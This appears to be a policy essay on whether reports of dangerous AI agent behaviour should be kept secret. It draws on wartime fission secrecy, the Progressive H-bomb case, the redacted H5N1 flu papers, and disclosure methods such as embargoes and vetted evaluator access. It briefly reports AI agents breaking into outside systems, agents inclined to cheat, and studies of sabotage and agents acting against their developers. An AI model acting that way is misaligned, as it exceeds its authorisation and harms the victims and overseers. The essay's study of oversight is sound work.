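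One of the withheld results was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon a good moderator, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split uranium more easily. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly later in 1940, gave up on carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But withholding the result also misled allied scientists. French physicists who escaped to England were committed to heavy water too, and the British followed their lead.

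The censors also depended on authors to recognize what was dangerous. In June 1940 *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step toward making plutonium for a bomb. Neptunium's discoverers at Berkeley had not connected their work with fission.

Withholding research can itself give information away. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and told Stalin so in a letter. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* suggests that this was arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to proceed. That may overstate its importance, since the Soviet Union also had spies. But an AI developer that reported incidents regularly and then stopped could send a similar signal.

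Secrecy also slowed the people it was meant to help. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear secrecy rules, quotes Szilard's December 1945 testimony to the Senate, in which he complained that the wartime bomb project gave each scientist only the information needed for his own task. As a result, he said, the Americans did not realize they could separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb until the British told them in 1941. Szilard thought that without these restrictions the bomb would have been ready before the invasion of Europe. His view is striking because he had done the most to start the secrecy, but nobody can test it, and he had quarreled with the project's managers.

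According to the same history, staff at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit. According to a later account, however, the staff already knew of the risk, and their equipment would have been safe anyway.

### Restricted Data

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technical information. Congress found it hard to draw a line between the two, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 made it less inclined to try. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled both under a new category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

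The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the first act and kept the category. The Department of Energy's summary of the current definition, *Restricted Data*, lists the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

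The definition of Restricted Data covers information on certain subjects regardless of who produced it, including private work. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it applies even to a student's independent discovery. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. Discussing Restricted Data is a crime only if the speaker intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that the information will be used that way. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

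Ordinary classification works differently. Its rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret | An authorized official decides, and must be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure | The definition in the statute |
| Whose information | Information the US government owns or controls, or that someone produced by or for it | Anyone's |
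| How long it lasts | Usually up to 10 years, or 25 if an official decides so, with a few exceptions | Until the government declassifies it |

Under the executive order, officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. They also may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. Patent secrecy orders, like those George Davida and Carl Nicolai received in 1978, fall between the two systems because they cover private inventions but require an official to act.

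An AI company's report on its own agents would normally be outside ordinary classification, because the government neither owns nor controls it. A report on a test run for the government could be classified. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models.

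### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers

A law that makes information secret from the moment it is created has little force unless the government can block publication in advance. US courts treat such a block, called a prior restraint, as more serious than punishment after publication because the public never sees the material. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that prior restraint could be allowed in narrow cases, such as to protect the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

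In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers six to three, holding that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. The majority did not agree on when such an order would be justified. Justice Potter Stewart thought publication would probably harm the national interest, but he was not convinced it would cause the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that could justify a restraint.

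The decision therefore left open the possibility of a valid prior restraint. When asked for an example, Alexander Bickel, who argued the case for the *Times*, said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland was a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. At his request, a congressman sent the Department of Energy questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions. Over six months Morland read public sources, toured weapons plants with the department's permission and interviewed employees. From this he pieced together the main principles of the hydrogen bomb.

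On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent his draft to the department and asked it to check the technical facts. Officials replied that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on March 8 the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) sets out both sides' arguments. The government accepted that some of the information in the article was public, but said the article also contained core information that nobody had published. It saw the danger in explaining certain concepts together for the first time. It also claimed the power to censor facts from public sources if combining them threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same facts, that other countries had them or could get them, and that conjecture about harm could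 not justify blocking publication in peacetime.

Warren first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists. They did not agree, and on March 26 he issued an injunction against publishing the disputed technical passages. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need large industries and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had not fully accounted for how neutrons from one fission cause others, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

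He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, threatened mainly embarrassment, and were not covered by any specific statute. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He seems to have decided the matter on what he called the "disparity of risk", because a later court could correct a mistaken ruling against the magazine but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

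That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for irreversible harms. But Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be without estimating how likely either was. The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting the bomb, or getting it sooner, which is a weaker claim than direct and immediate damage. If a small chance of annihilation is enough to justify blocking publication, the government could suppress almost any technical article about nuclear weapons.

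It is also unclear how much Morland added to what was already public. For years an MIT professor, George Rathjens, had challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. But a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter wrote a similar article after a week in public libraries. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, described this in remarks that June, archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979). He added that the court order forbade him to say whether the reporter's article was accurate.

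Secrecy weakened the defense in other ways. Morland and the editors could not attend the closed hearings because they had refused security clearances, which would have required them to promise not to publish. Their lawyers could attend but were not allowed to tell them what was said. Warren relied on written statements and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts.

More information kept coming out. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake did not make the report public. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court statements had confirmed Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources.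 The department classified their letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own bomb design from public sources. The government then dropped its case as moot. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal without ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* published the article in November. About two decades later, Morland was still arguing that nuclear bomb secrets are a hoax.

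No higher court decided whether Warren was right, or whether Congress may make a private citizen's work secret from the moment it is created. His preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Two congressional subcommittees examined the doctrine afterwards, but Congress left it in place. Whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979 is disputed, so the spread Warren feared has not clearly happened. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, since a country would still have needed the industry and scientists to build a bomb.

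### Could the rule cover AI incident reports?

Existing law might already cover a few of these reports. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, ask when an AI model could be born secret. If people can download a model and extract nuclear weapons information from it, the model, or part of it, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information in it. If the developer keeps the model private and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use.

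Their proposal concerns nuclear information, but a report of agent behavior could include some. Suppose an agent pieced together a nuclear bomb design during a test. That part of the transcript would apparently be Restricted Data before any official had seen it, and the developer could not safely show it to an evaluator who lacked a clearance. The rest of the report would be unaffected.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources. Such models would undercut the government's argument in the *Progressive* case, which depended on public facts being hard to combine.

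A new law that made information about dangerous agent behavior secret from the moment it was created would go much further. The closest attempt was the NSA's bill on cryptography in the late 1970s, which did not become law.

There is still a serious argument for an automatic secrecy rule. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the government could explain the rule to each of them and check that they followed it. Some of what agents produce could be catastrophic if misused, such as a way to make a virus more dangerous or to attack a power grid through a flaw that takes years to repair. An agent can produce such a method in hours and leave it in millions of words of transcript. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide first, and it doesn't normally cover a private company's files. An automatic rule would protect the method until someone had read it. Warren's point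 about irreversibility also applies, because a company can publish a withheld method later but can't take back a published one.

The failure of 1939 adds little to the case for a binding law on AI incidents. Joliot refused to withhold his results partly because he expected others to publish first, and a law could have relieved that pressure. AI developers aren't under the same pressure, because they aren't racing to publish their incidents.

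The first difficulty is defining what would be secret. A description of a hydrogen bomb from the 1950s can still help a country that wants one, because the principles don't change, but a software flaw that an agent exploits may be harmless within weeks. A law would also have to describe kinds of dangerous behavior that nobody has seen yet. Even in nuclear physics, Congress could not separate basic from technical information, so it controlled both. A similarly broad law on "unauthorized actions by AI agents" would make even the fact that an incident had happened secret.

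Such a law would also restrict the victims. Under a rule that applies no matter who produced the information, Hugging Face might have needed the government's permission to tell its users about the break-in. OpenAI might have needed permission for the announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A US law would also do little to stop a developer in China from publicizing what its own agents had done, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot from publishing.

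Outside scrutiny would suffer too. Under conditions like those in the *Progressive* case, METR's investigators would have needed clearances to read OpenAI's transcripts, and might not have been allowed to share their correction about the agents' motive. Secrecy can also make a danger look worse than it is. When the Soviet Union tested a new bomb in August 1953, newspapers announced that it had a hydrogen bomb. The device was a fission bomb boosted by fusion, but secrecy prevented American scientists from telling the public.

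An automatic rule would also make abuse harder to detect. An official who classifies a document to hide an embarrassing mistake breaks the executive order, and somebody can challenge the decision. If the information is secret by definition, nobody has to decide to classify it or give a reason.

These objections seem decisive against making all incident reports secret. They are weaker against a narrow rule covering a few kinds of weapons information, whether a person or an AI agent produced it. Even in the *Progressive* case, the government sought to remove only certain technical passages. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle, warned the court that similar disputes could arise over other technologies. It gave the example of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Such research might one day reveal means of destruction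 that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

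## Did withholding part of the H5N1 flu papers work?

The Federation's prediction came true in late 2011, when two teams of virologists tried to publish experiments on bird flu. The US government asked them to leave out the details, and the Dutch government treated one of the papers as an export. Both papers appeared in full the next year.

H5N1 is a flu strain that spreads easily among birds. It rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress. The true death rate is probably lower, since doctors are less likely to test mild cases. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily among mammals.

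Two US-funded teams, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, separately found that a small number of genetic changes let H5N1 pass through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers often use ferrets because flu affects ferrets and people in some of the same ways. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's team found that its virus spread less well than seasonal flu. No one knows how either virus would behave in people.

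This is dual-use research, meaning it can be used to protect people or to harm them. A laboratory that monitors wild viruses could use the list of genetic changes to recognize a dangerous virus early, and someone else could use the list to try to make one. The most useful part of these papers was therefore also the most dangerous, which is less often true of a report on an AI agent.

### The board changes its mind

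Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for both projects, did not recognize that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts, Kawaoka's to *Nature* and Fouchier's to *Science*. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts.

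The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government announced the advice, which was not binding, on December 20. Officials had little power over the journals and had tried and failed in 2005 to influence the publication of a paper on botulinum toxin.

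Both teams reluctantly agreed to the cuts. On January 20, 2012, they and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which they later extended to January 2013. Some scientists opposed publishing the details at all. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, argued in *The fight over flu* (2012) that an H5N1 virus that spread like pandemic flu would be "an ultimate biological weapon unknown even in science fiction".

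In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" and preferred to publish both papers in full after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. The group was not neutral. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) lists Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them among the participants. The group also included people from countries where the virus was circulating, who had the most to lose if the papers were wrongly published or wrongly withheld.

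The US government then asked its own board to review the papers again. On March 30 the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the genetic changes did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data might improve surveillance of wild viruses, and they worried that American secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started with.

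Eighteen experts read the same manuscript and disagreed about what the virus in it could do. The board had also heard a classified briefing and seen unpublished data on the virus, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier's revision made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Because this clarified his original results, the first vote may have rested partly on a misunderstanding.

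One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, charged in a leaked letter that federal officials had planned the March meeting to produce a reversal, according to CIDRAP (2012). NIH replied with its own letter. Another member, Michael Imperiale, voted knowing that the board's original plan was no longer available. "We were told that due to various legal and security impediments", he said in NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a system for sharing the details with only some people would be impossible. The board had to choose between releasing all the details and releasing none, which was a big reason it chose full release.

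*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

### Why partial publication failed

Under the December plan, the journals would print the conclusions and the government would give the missing details to people who needed them. NIH promised "secure access to the information to those with a legitimate need" in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). Nobody managed to build a system for providing that access, and without one, redaction would have kept the details from the laboratories best placed to use them.

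The first obstacle was legal. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to restrict who could read their papers, they lost the export-control exemption for openly shared research, and both US and Dutch controls began to apply. The organizers of the March meeting therefore needed export licenses from both governments before the invited foreign experts could read the revised papers. Those experts got paper copies and had to return them.

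A permanent system would have needed such permissions for public health and veterinary laboratories in many countries, some of them politically awkward. Universities faced a related problem at home. Gottron and Shea explain that if the government requires a security review before publication, the work no longer counts as fundamental research, so the rule on deemed exports could apply to a foreign student in the same laboratory.

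Nobody had settled who would run the system either. Some organization would have had to store the withheld details, decide who qualified to see them, send them securely, and punish anyone who passed them on. It would also have had to decide what scientists with access could publish about later work that built on them. Scientific publishers had no experience running such a system. The WHO group called the practical problems "insurmountable", at least in the time available.

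Even a well-run system would have had trouble sharing the details widely enough while keeping them secret. Surveillance is more useful when more laboratories take part, but a secret is harder to keep among several hundred people than among ten. The details were most useful to people near infected poultry, who were scattered across Asia and the Middle East and worked for governments with very different security standards.

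Some of the information had also already been shared. Fouchier had spoken about his results in Malta, and the journals' editors and peer reviewers had read complete manuscripts before the board did. It is not publicly known how many copies existed by December. Flu researchers also discuss unpublished work at seminars and in private, and a government that decides months later to restrict a result can't find out who has heard it.

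The WHO group also objected that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed, because the experiments used standard methods. Time's *Should Journals Describe How Scientists Made a Killer Flu?* raised the same possibility, which is an example of Bostrom's idea hazard. This objection seems weaker than it first looks, because if the missing details were easy to recover, public health laboratories could have recovered them too and would have lost little from redaction. The group could consistently call the details both easy to work out and urgently needed only if working them out required experiments that surveillance laboratories would not do. In that case, redaction would have slowed an attacker too.

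Withholding the details also threatened an international agreement on sharing flu viruses. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks send virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011, after several years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's members had agreed that those countries should share in the benefits of the resulting research. Both teams had received their samples through the WHO's network. A country that supplied the virus but could not read the results would have had good reason to stop sending samples, which could have harmed surveillance more than withholding the details of two papers would.

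Most of these problems came from trying to invent a system in a few months, after the papers were written, so they are not arguments against giving sensitive details to selected readers in general. Both the majority and the minority of the board still wanted a way to do that, and the board urged the government to create one quickly for the next case. *Science*'s editor supported an international system. *Nature*'s editors said they would still consider rejecting a dangerous paper, but according to Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012), they would no longer consider cutting its key findings or having someone else send the full version to selected readers.

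An AI developer is in a somewhat better position to control who reads withheld material. OpenAI could let three investigators read transcripts on its own premises because it controlled every copy and only had to admit a few readers.

### The Dutch export license

The March vote allowed Kawaoka's paper to be published, but Fouchier's was still held up because he worked in the Netherlands. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, and officials saw an export license as the only tool they had. On March 7 the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit.

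Fouchier thought his work was basic research and therefore exempt from the license requirement. He called the demand for a license censorship, and at first he planned to submit the revised paper without one, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. The government had to act before he submitted it. He pointed out that once *Science* had the manuscript, the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish it, and Dutch law couldn't prevent that.

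After a meeting in The Hague on April 23, Fouchier applied for the license under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted it on April 27. The license demand held up the paper for about four weeks after the American board approved it and led to no known cuts.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the license requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court upheld the requirement, which meant that similar studies in the Netherlands would need a license too. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeals judges thought the lower court should never have taken up the case, because Fouchier had applied for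 the license and received it. As in the Bernstein and *Progressive* cases, the litigation ended without a lasting answer to the main question, here whether the exemption for basic research covered the paper. A Dutch virologist with a similar manuscript would still not have known whether it needed a license.

### Was full publication the right decision?

Supporters of publication expected it to help mainly with surveillance and vaccine planning. Each of the genetic changes that Fouchier's team identified had already turned up in wild viruses, though not all in the same one, so laboratories could watch for combinations of them. Health officials could use the findings to decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. *Nature*'s editors concluded in February 2012 that withholding the papers posed a greater risk to human health than publishing them did to security.

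The six dissenters doubted that these benefits would come soon. They argued that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They also argued that wild viruses might evolve by a different route from the laboratory viruses, and that watching for the published mutations could distract people from more important ones. Kawaoka himself thought it better to look for the dangerous traits than for a fixed list of mutations.

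The majority wrote that the data "may" benefit surveillance and that the idea needed more research. This was a forecast, and the vote is not evidence that it came true. The most certain benefit was learning that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals at all, and a redacted paper would have provided that. The case for publishing the rest depended on how much use surveillance laboratories would make of it. No publicly known attack has used the papers, but that is only mildly reassuring, because very few people have both the skill to use them and a wish to start a pandemic.

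Since no sharing system existed, the board's second decision looks defensible for Kawaoka's paper and like a much closer call for Fouchier's. If the dissenters were right about Fouchier's virus, it might have been worth waiting another year for governments to build such a system. The actual delay, about eight months from the first review to publication of the second paper, gave both teams time to clarify what their viruses could and could not do.

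Many critics thought the argument about publication missed a larger danger, that a modified virus might escape from a laboratory. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, has long wanted stricter oversight for that reason. Some critics noted that the virus behind the 1918 pandemic killed a smaller share of the people it infected than H5N1 does, and concluded that no likely benefit could justify the experiments. Redacting a paper doesn't reduce the risk of an escape, except perhaps by discouraging other laboratories from repeating the work, so people who hold this view think the experiments should have been rejected before they were funded.

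### From judging papers to judging experiments

The US government moved in that direction before the papers appeared, releasing a new policy on March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review. The board agreed that officials should identify such problems early in a project. Later policies used the term "gain-of-function" for research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily.

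| Year | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded for seven types of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Policy on institutional oversight | Universities and other institutions had to screen their own researchers' projects |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Agencies were to give extra review, before funding, to work likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
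| 2024 | Combined policy | Would have replaced the earlier measures and covered more experiments from May 6, 2025 |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

In the first review, NIH checked 785 projects on the listed pathogens and toxins and classified 10 as research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Those numbers suggested that the problem was small enough to manage, but the review didn't cover dangerous research on unlisted pathogens. In 2001 researchers working with mousepox, which was not on the later list, had unexpectedly produced a virus that overcame vaccination in mice, and people feared that someone could do the same with smallpox.

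The 2024 policy came close to satisfying both camps. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), although he was disappointed that the government would not publish details of the risky research it evaluated. Scientists who feared overregulation were also largely optimistic. But the policy never took effect, because President Trump signed the executive order on May 5, 2025, one day before it was due to start. He gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, and they missed that deadline by more than ten months.

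The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) drops the list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce, do produce, or carry a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the experiments could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and changing which hosts it can infect, so the 2011 flu experiments would probably not qualify for funding today. An independent body reviews borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

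Lipsitch, now at Stanford, is less happy with this version. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says that officials could carry it out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Some evidence supports that concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 will stay paused for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

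The policy was due to take effect in stages, with the review body in place by mid-October, guidance for institutions by mid-November, and the institutions' own review committees by mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

The 2026 policy is much less strict about publication. It tells researchers to describe their precautions if a journal asks, and suggests that editors "consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts. It does not create the system for sharing sensitive results that the board called essential in 2012. The government has mostly stopped trying to decide what a finished paper may contain, and instead tries to keep federal money from funding the experiment.

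That solution does not carry over to AI incidents, because nobody proposes them in advance. Developers could have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins by not running a particular test or by running it without an internet connection. But the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had been asked to research medical spending, a task no review committee would have thought to forbid. By the time a developer has anything to report, the agent has already acted, and the developer can only decide whom to tell, how much and when.

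The closest parallel in the 2026 policy is its rule for unexpected results like the mousepox finding. If federally funded work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and privately notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The rule leaves publication for later, so it avoids the argument over redaction that took up most of a year in the flu case.

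## How can a report be published in part?

The redaction of the H5N1 papers failed largely because no system existed for sending the missing details to the people who needed them. AI developers can draw on existing methods. Software companies have used embargoes for decades, and several AI companies now let outside evaluators read confidential evidence and publish some of their findings. These methods differ in how much the public can check.

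| Method | What stays hidden | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Details of a weakness, until a set date | Very little at first, then everything |
| Public summary, with the full version for a regulator | Whatever the summary leaves out | Whether the summary fits other public facts |
| Pooled anonymous reports | Which company had which incident | Patterns, but no single incident |
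| Access for vetted researchers | Most of the raw evidence | The researchers' reasoning, and any evidence they may print |
| An evaluator's statement about omissions | The omitted passages | Which subjects are missing, if the evaluator can describe them |

### Embargoes

An embargo is an agreed delay before publication, usually to let someone fix a flaw. Software embargoes normally have a fixed length. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, generally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120 days. Google's Project Zero cuts its usual 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix.

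In July 2025 Project Zero also began giving the public early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product and says when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. An AI developer could do the same after an incident. OpenAI promised to report on the Hugging Face attack after finishing its review, but it kept the power to decide when the review was finished. A published date would have let outsiders see whether the report was late.

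Embargoes can leak, especially when many people have to prepare the repair. In June 2017 Google researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that let one program read another's data. The companies planned to announce them on January 9, 2018, but outside programmers noticed hurried changes to the Linux operating system and guessed what they were for, so the companies had to publish six days early. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that Intel had told some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Somebody has to choose who is told early, and the people left out can't object because they don't know the report exists.

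An embargo works well for the software flaws in an agent incident, such as those in JFrog's products, but less well for the agent's behavior, because nobody can tell exactly when a model stopped being inclined to cheat. A developer that promises to publish "when the problem is fixed" may never have to. Setting a fixed date avoids this. Developers can also publish the cause of the behavior while a related software flaw remains under embargo.

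### A summary for the public, the full version for a regulator

A developer can also publish a summary and give the complete report to a regulator. California's law on frontier developers already lets companies redact the safety documents they must publish, if they justify the redactions and keep the full text. When only a summary is public, people rely on the regulator to compare it with the complete report. The regulator can't do this if it lacks time or expertise, or if the developer gives it too little information. The EU's AI Office complained that OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face attack gave it too little information.

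A summary can also give the wrong impression even if every sentence in it is true. Anthropic produces public and private versions of its Risk Reports on the dangers of its own models. In the public version from August 2026, it reported a significant speedup from AI, but one below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

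The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered the difference in tone from the public version alone.

Redactions at least show readers where something is missing. A report with no redactions can contain less evidence than a heavily redacted one if it only summarizes its results. In February 2026, METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and included a synopsis of the redactions in its public review. A different Anthropic report that month contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring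 and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

### Pooled anonymous reports

In a pooled scheme, several companies send reports to a neutral body, which removes the companies' names and publishes what the incidents have in common. NASA's reporting system for pilots works this way. In AI, the nearest equivalent so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR wrote a private report for each company and a joint report for the public. The companies could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

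METR named the four participants, and complete anonymity would have been hard to achieve. If four companies contribute to a pool, each recognizes its own incidents and knows that any other incident came from one of the remaining three. The month of the incident or the kind of test may be enough to identify the company. Journalists and former employees can make similar guesses.

Removing names can also mislead readers about how common a problem is. If a neutral body had removed the names of both Irregular and its customers, readers might have mistaken Irregular's one faulty test for several unrelated failures. But keeping Irregular's name would have exposed its customers to suspicion. The public also can't tell whether a drop in pooled reports means agents have improved or one company has stopped contributing.

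Sharing reports privately among developers would avoid some of these problems, but the public would learn nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that such sharing has been tried and is very difficult in practice, because giving detailed information to a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, finds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, and that they publish too little practical detail to be as helpful as they could be. If that is right, withholding such detail from the public usually means withholding it from other developers too.

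### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can let vetted researchers read what it won't publish and then write their own account. Anthropic describes this as its alternative to publishing everything relevant to safety. In October 2026 it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for paid use of public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either case, but it counted both as near misses. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to have researchers read transcripts on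 the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, instead of sending them copies.

How much the public learns from this method depends on what the researchers are allowed to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of a four-month assessment at OpenAI, announced in November by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

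The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. It can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken recollection, but a correct and embarrassing remark may also stay private if no document confirms it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers could at least learn of the disagreement.

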